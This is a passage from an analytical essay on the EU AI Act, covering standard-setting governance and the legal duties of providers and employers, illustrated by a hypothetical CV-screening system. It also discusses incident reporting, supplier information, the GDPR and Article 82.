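Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the main objection to this arrangement in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They argued that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. Providers may interpret the Act themselves, but most will follow a standard because it is cheaper and safer. CEN and CENELEC had little experience with fundamental rights, and many groups that represent affected people lacked the money and expertise to take part effectively. The elected European Parliament had no binding veto over the standards.

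In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier because stone under a Dublin youth centre had swollen and damaged the building. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, so the Court can interpret it. The judgment also requires the Commission to monitor the drafting of such standards closely and check the final text.

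In the same judgment, the Court held that the presumption in EU construction law did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was fit for purpose under the sales contract. By analogy, a rejected applicant's discrimination claim would not fail merely because the company had followed a standard on bias. This weakens the objection that committees have the last word on rights. But few applicants sue, and for the rest the standard may be the only rule that affects how engineers build the system.

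In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused because of copyright. The Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them. Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, anyone can therefore ask it for that standard.

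The ruling left the drafting process largely closed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the JTC 21 group that drafts several of the main standards. The European Commission (2025) had told the organisation that data protection and copyright prevented wide publication, but that anyone could apply to take part through a national standards body. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission added that the Court's reasoning did not apply to drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect before citation.

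Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more open procedures. She also made a series of suggestions, which her office announced on 27 November.

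The Commission's argument about legal effect is a sound reading of the judgment but weak as policy, because the committee has already made its choices by the time a standard has legal effect. An association of returning parents can learn from the final text what the standard requires, but not which stricter version the committee rejected or who opposed it. Joining a national body late in the process also helps little. ETUC reported that the measures CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 to speed up the work included small drafting groups of experts who were already active.

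Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate JTC 21. The Commission replies that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts, according to a March 2025 questionnaire. But the Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could also include consultants with industry clients, so the complainant wants consultants to name their clients. The standards bodies do not publish the experts' affiliations, so outsiders cannot determine who dominates the committee.

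Some of the Commission's other evidence is stronger. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, but these sums cover all their work on standards, including those for toys and lifts. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

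Bisconti and Galisai defend standards on practical grounds. Without them, every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would have to judge evidence in many different forms. An authority that examined 20 hiring tools might find 20 definitions of accuracy. Common test methods and report formats would let it compare the products and notice when one had become worse. Bisconti and Galisai also concede that this is hard for AI, where test methods are immature and results vary between runs.

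Their case is convincing for methods and formats, which engineers understand better than legislators. It is less convincing for questions such as how many qualified people with career breaks a system may wrongly reject. Bisconti and Galisai would leave such thresholds to separate standards for each sector, but committees would write those too. If standards set no thresholds at all, each provider would set its own, also in private and with an even stronger commercial interest than the committees have. Removing value judgements from standards would therefore put them under democratic control only if the legislature or the Commission made them instead.

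BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes such a division. The consumer organisation wants EU law to exclude certain subjects from standardisation, including the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights, and to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. The division would be hard to make, because a choice that looks technical, such as which of two measures of bias to use, can decide who gets an interview. But the legislature could at least require standards bodies to identify such choices, publish the arguments and leave the decision to a public authority. Common specifications already offer a legal form for such decisions.

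The Commission has proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012, Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* for the industry-supported think tank OpenForum Europe. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, so JTC 21 will probably finish its first standards for Articles 9 to 15 under the present rules.

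## Why a compliant design can still fall short of the law

Even if JTC 21 finishes its standards in time and the CV-screening system passes every technical check in them, the company or its customers could still break the law. Some duties fall on people, a supplier may hold the evidence, systems change after their assessment, and other laws also apply. The AI Act also lets an authority act against a system that meets all of the Act's requirements.

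### Duties that software cannot carry out

Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime and evaluate whether the system still meets the essential requirements. The company's logs and alerts supply the data, but someone has to read them. If the only employee who does so leaves and nobody replaces her, the company breaches Article 72 even though its software has not changed.

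The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The original Article 72(3), reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for a binding template for the plan. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced the template with guidance that the Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools.

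Reporting an incident requires legal judgement as well as data. On 3 April 2028, the employer's recruiters finish rereading all 1,000 CVs and find that the system shortlisted only 12 of the 60 qualified applicants with a career break. The employer tells the company the same day. Under Article 73, the company must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority once it has established a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, here by 18 April.

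Article 3(49) defines serious incidents to include those that lead, even indirectly, to an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Whether the employer's hiring round qualifies depends on whether it involved unlawful discrimination. A court would have to examine why the applicants took their breaks and whether the job justified the requirement, which might take years. The company can file an incomplete report first and add to it later, so reporting on suspicion is safer.

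Meanwhile, the developers want to block the phrase "no gaps in employment" immediately. But under Article 73(6), a provider must inform the authorities before it changes the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The company therefore keeps a working copy of the old version and tells the authority before it releases the fix.

According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* page, the authority then informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights and takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The Commission should have issued guidance on these reports by August 2025, but Buscemi and colleagues' *MARLA* still described it as a draft in September 2026.

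The employer also has duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the system's instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A vacancy's job requirements are input data, so the recruiter who typed "no gaps in employment" against the instructions may have put the employer in breach of its duties on both instructions and input data.

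Article 26(5) also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it according to its instructions may create a risk. This recruiter ignored the instructions, so on a literal reading the employer does not have to suspend the system, although it must still report a serious incident. An employer could easily miss such details, since only five of the 12 compliance checkers that Tao and colleagues examined covered Article 26.

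Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Whether an employer must do this depends on what kind of organisation it is.

| Employer using the CV-screening system | Does it owe an assessment? |
|---|---|
| Private retailer | No |
| Town council | Yes |
| Private hospital that provides public healthcare | Probably |
| Private bank that also uses AI for credit scoring | Only for the credit-scoring system |

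The hospital probably owes one because the European Commission's *Recital 96* page names healthcare among the public services that private companies can provide.

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the town council would have to describe its recruitment process, how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks to them. It would also have to explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if a risk materialises, including how applicants can complain. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. The council may draw on an existing assessment by the software company, but the company cannot know who handles complaints at the town hall.

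*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states may exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers. If so, a country could also require private employers to carry out these assessments, but could not set its own accuracy threshold for the software.

Defenders of compliance by design can fairly say that it covers the provider's organisation as well as its product, since Article 17 already requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for monitoring and incident reports. They can add that a private employer not covered by Article 27 will usually still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which covers some of the same issues. But the employer is a separate organisation, and although the provider can send it a checklist, it can't give the employer's recruiters time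 to follow it.

### Evidence in a supplier's hands

The company must prove that its system complies, but the developer of the language model may hold some of the evidence. Punzi and colleagues studied this problem in November 2026 with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They first agreed on terms and on a concrete case, a recruitment system built on another company's model. Then they turned the Act's requirements into questions and looked for information that a provider would still lack.

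The resulting toolkit, HR-RAI, splits Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items, each with between one and 22 questions, for a total of 488. Developers answer with evidence such as test reports, and the compliance team checks that the evidence satisfies every item. The CV-screening company could answer some questions fully and others only in part.

| Question, in short | What the company can show | What it may lack |
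|---|---|---|
| How did you choose the labels for testing? | The audit by two recruiters and the rule on part-time work | Nothing |
| Which features do you assume predict job performance? | Its instructions to the model, and ablation tests | How the model weighs those features internally |
| How does the system compute the score, and can you see the third party's part? | The pass mark and the results of its own tests | The model's training methods and design choices |
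| Which failures of outside systems could cause errors? | Version control and a plan for outages | The supplier's planned changes, unless the contract requires notice |

These questions are more demanding than those in a simple checklist because many require the provider to explain how or why it made a choice. But nobody has yet tested whether companies that use HR-RAI comply better. Six of the study's 15 authors work for the bank, and no applicants took part. Punzi and colleagues propose involving affected people and running user studies. One question still refers to Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment deleted in July, so a company should check every question against the current text.

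The most important finding concerns what model developers must disclose. Article 53 requires them to prepare two sets of documentation. Annex XI lists what the AI Office and national authorities can request, and Annex XII lists the smaller minimum that companies building on the model receive.

| Information about the language model | Authorities | The company |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do and how to integrate it | Yes | Yes |
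| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer cleaned them | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them | Yes | Not listed |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Yes | Not listed |

Suppose an authority asks the company what the model's developer did to find bias against women in the training data. The company forwards the question to the developer, which sends the Annex XII documentation and calls the rest a trade secret. The authority can still turn to the AI Office, which can demand documents from model developers. The authority could therefore rule against the company based on documents the company has never seen.

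The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard form for this documentation. According to Punzi and colleagues, the form largely keeps the same division between authorities and companies, and developers do not have to sign the code.

The law offers the company more help than the two lists suggest. Annex XII is only a minimum, and Article 53(1)(b) also requires the documentation to enable companies to meet their own obligations under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that model developers must therefore supply the information that companies need for their data duties under Article 10. Arguably, this includes the origin and original purpose of personal data in the training set. An employer carrying out a data protection impact assessment needs information from the company, which in turn needs it from the model's developer. The scope of this argument depends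 on whether "training data" in Article 10 includes data that someone else used to train the model, which is unsettled.

The written agreement under Article 25(4) is the company's other tool. The 2026 amendment strengthened it by expressly naming AI models and adding fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). Punzi and colleagues do not discuss these changes. The agreement must specify the "necessary" information, but a firm with 30 employees has little power to dispute a large developer's view of what is necessary. The AI Office may recommend model contract terms, which would help, but it had not published any when the study appeared.

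Two points in Article 25 remain unclear. First, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, paragraph 5 protects trade secrets when an original provider hands over information to a new one, but it does not mention the agreements with suppliers. A supplier would probably rely on the preamble, which does protect its trade secrets under those agreements. Second, Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components but not open-source general-purpose models. Read literally, the provision would require a developer that lets anyone download its model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies it does not know about.

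The company can also test the finished system, and its ablation tests show more about how a career break affects a score than a description of the training data could. Paul and Nandy add that a company normally has to document only the layers it controls and can rely on the developer's summary for the rest. These points make the missing information less dangerous for applicants, but they do not help the company if an authority decides that Article 10 requires evidence about the model's own data.

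### Systems and uses that change

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when assessed. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The same paragraph exempts changes the provider determined and documented in advance, but its wording covers only systems that continue to learn after sale. The CV-screening system does not continue to learn, so the company has to rely on the general definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23), which excludes changes the provider planned in its first assessment.

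Under its plan, the company can adopt a new version of the same language model if the system passes all its tests again. Suppose that with a new version, the system shortlists 43% of qualified people with a career break and 45.5% of those without one. Both groups do better than before, when the rates were 41% and 43%. But the gap has grown from 2 to 2.5 points, and with 2,000 CVs in each group, the upper confidence limit for the gap is about 5.1 points, just above the company's limit of five. The company can keep the old version, which serves both groups worse, or raise its limit and assess the system again.

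It is harder to tell when an unplanned change requires a new assessment. Paul and Nandy conclude that updating the documents their credit-advice chatbot searches does not require one, even though its answers become less accurate, because the model itself is the same. That reading is doubtful because the definition of "substantial modification" refers to a change to the system that affects its compliance, and a sharp fall in accuracy could do that even if the model is unchanged. Buscemi and colleagues list the term's meaning among the questions that regulators still have to settle. A technical specification from the standards body ETSI deals with continuous assessment, but it is not a harmonised standard and, according to Paul and Nandy, does not define which changes to a language model should trigger a new check.

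Their own proposal is a reasonable way for a company to prepare. Minor warning signs trigger automatic tests within four hours, more serious ones trigger a manual review within 48 hours, and a newly discovered model ability triggers a full reassessment. A company with this kind of plan can handle most technical changes by design.

The company has less control over what customers do. Suppose the employer uploads the CVs of its 200 existing employees and uses the scores to decide whom to make redundant. The company never tested the system for this, and its instructions forbid it. It is hard to determine whether the employer has become a provider. Article 25(1)(c) covers a new purpose only for systems that were not already high-risk, and this one was. Article 25(1)(b) covers substantial modifications, which can include a new purpose, but the definition begins with "a change to an AI system",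 and the employer did not change the software. On a literal reading, the employer has only breached its duty to follow the instructions. A court might still treat it as the provider, because otherwise nobody would have to assess the system for dismissals.

The rule is clearer for an employer that becomes a provider by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. Since the 2026 amendment, the chatbot's maker must help the employer, including by giving it information on known failure modes and targeted access for testing. But if the maker has ruled out high-risk uses, the employer has all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to the maker and should deter some employers. If an employer goes ahead anyway, the maker, which understands the chatbot best, has no duty to help make it safe for applicants.

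Companies can also change roles by altering a model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and one company can be several of these. If the CV-screening company fine-tuned the language model on old applications, it would not necessarily take on the duties of a model provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this happens only in certain cases under Commission guidance of July 2025. The suggested threshold is fine-tuning that uses one third of the computing power used to train the original model, which a small company is unlikely to reach. The company would remain the provider of the recruitment system whatever it did to the model.

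### Other laws that apply at the same time

Recital 63 states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national law. It adds that the Act provides a legal basis for processing personal data only where it expressly says so, as it now does for detecting bias. The employer must therefore also comply with the GDPR, equality law on indirect discrimination, and labour law, none of which the technical checks cover.

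The most immediate problem is the GDPR, whose Article 22 in principle prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

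In the employer's recruitment round, the system left 820 people off the shortlist and nobody opened their CVs. Because the score decided the outcome each time, this was very probably automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if a recruiter clicked "confirm" at the end. The system could still have met every requirement of Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not require someone to read each CV. If the company runs the scoring on the employer's behalf, the employer is mainly responsible. If the company sells scores as its own service, as SCHUFA does, the Article 22 prohibition can apply to it as well.

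Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for decisions that are based on explicit consent, authorised by national or EU law, or necessary to enter into a contract. Applicants who need a job can hardly give free consent. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that full automation may be necessary for an employer to draw up a shortlist from tens of thousands of applications. This employer had 1,000, which a recruiter could read in 50 hours. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

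A designer who had Article 22 in mind could avoid much of this problem by having the software rank everyone but hold back each rejection until a recruiter had reviewed the CV. The weakness therefore comes from designing for the AI Act alone. But the review has to be genuine, which depends on how well people can oversee the software and how much time the employer gives them.

The Act requires employers to inform workers about the system, but it allows national labour law to go further and give workers a say before the employer switches it on. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's consent for guidelines on selecting new staff, including, since 2021, guidelines drawn up by AI. The works council also has a say over technology that can monitor employees. The company built the CV-screening system's logs to provide evidence of human oversight. Because the logs record which recruiter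 typed each requirement and how many seconds she spent on each CV, they may need the works council's agreement.

Courts enforce such rules. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, France, ordered an employer to suspend new AI tools because it had started using them in a pilot phase before the works council finished its consultation. Even a technically perfect system would have been suspended. The company can help its customers by making individual time stamps optional, but an employer that turns them off loses one way to notice when recruiters approve scores without reading the CVs.

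An applicant who suffers a loss must also rely on other laws for compensation. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes that the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed and later withdrew, would have made fault easier to prove through disclosure duties and rebuttable presumptions.

### A compliant system that still presents a risk

Article 82 of the AI Act covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Suppose ten large employers in one region use the CV-screening system for similar vacancies, and the same qualified people with career breaks apply to all of them. The system shortlists 41% of this group each time. If the ten employers made independent decisions, only about 0.5% of the group (0.59^10) would never be shortlisted. If the system ranks each person the same way every time, as many as 59% could be rejected by all ten employers.

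The technical checks would not reveal this. People without career breaks face almost the same pattern, so the gap between the groups stays at two points and the software passes the company's test. The company mentions repeated rejection in its risk file, but it set its threshold by considering each vacancy separately, when it had only a few customers. The risk grew as the company sold the software to more customers, even though the software did not change.

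An authority that has sufficient reason to suspect a risk first evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. It must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups, according to ai-act-law.eu. It can inspect documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page. If it finds a breach, it orders corrections or takes the system off the market. If it finds no breach but still sees a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require measures to remove the risk, according to the Commission's *Article 82* page. In this example, it could require the company to fill some places at random from applicants with nearly equal scores, so that the same people do not always lose.

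The company would have to correct every affected system it has sold in the EU. The Commission would then consult the countries and companies involved and decide whether the measure was justified. Article 82 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 82* page, but hiring tools do not become high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

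Article 82 is hard to reconcile with Article 9(5), which already requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. EU product law defines a product "presenting a risk" as one whose potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The better reading is that Article 9 concerns risks the provider could reasonably have reduced with the knowledge it had at the time, while Article 82 covers dangers that emerge later or arise because many organisations use the same system. Otherwise, any system presenting a risk would have failed to comply with Article 9, and Article 82 would almost never apply.

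On this reading, conformity is evidence that a system deserves trust, but not proof. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt criticised the Act for equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Article 82 partly addresses this criticism, because it allows an authority to reject the provider's judgement even when the provider did nothing wrong. But the authority still judges the system by its risk, and applicants still have no say in what risk is acceptable. The article also depends on someone noticing the pattern. A person with ten rejections may not know that the same software was behind all of them, so she has little reason to complain to an authority.

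Conformity still has value for providers, even though Article 82 lets an authority intervene against a system that complies with the Act. The authority has to identify a risk, consult the national body responsible for fundamental rights, and defend its measure before the Commission. A provider that complied with the Act also has a good argument against any fine, unless it then ignores the authority's order.

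### A first level of conformity, or a misleading promise

Punzi and colleagues describe compliance with the Act's technical requirements as "only a first level of conformity". Full compliance also depends on procedures and governance suited to the sector. On this view, the company's design work is a necessary base for the other levels. The career-break case supports this view, because without the log the company could not have found out why the system had passed over qualified applicants and would have had little to put in its incident report.

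A more sceptical reading is that the gap is wide enough to make "compliance by design" misleading. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act product safety legislation at heart. But much of the harm in hiring comes from how an employer uses the product. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* adds that more documentation in a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification. The company chose, ran and recorded most of the checks that its system passed. An employer that reads "compliant by design" in a brochure may believe that buying the system frees it from its own duties.

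The sceptics are right about the brochure, but their argument does not refute compliance by design as a way of working. Better design could have prevented the automated rejections, handled most changes to the model and reduced, though not removed, the company's dependence on its supplier. It could not have replaced consulting the works council or staffing the employer's recruitment office, and it could not have shown what happens when ten employers buy the same system.

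The idea of a first level is also misleading because it suggests that engineers can finish their part before anyone else begins. The GDPR affects when the software may send a rejection letter, and a works council may decide what the logs can record. If the company learned of these demands only after the technical checks, it would have to redesign its product. It should involve employers, workers and data protection lawyers before it settles the design, and state in its sales materials which duties remain with the customer.
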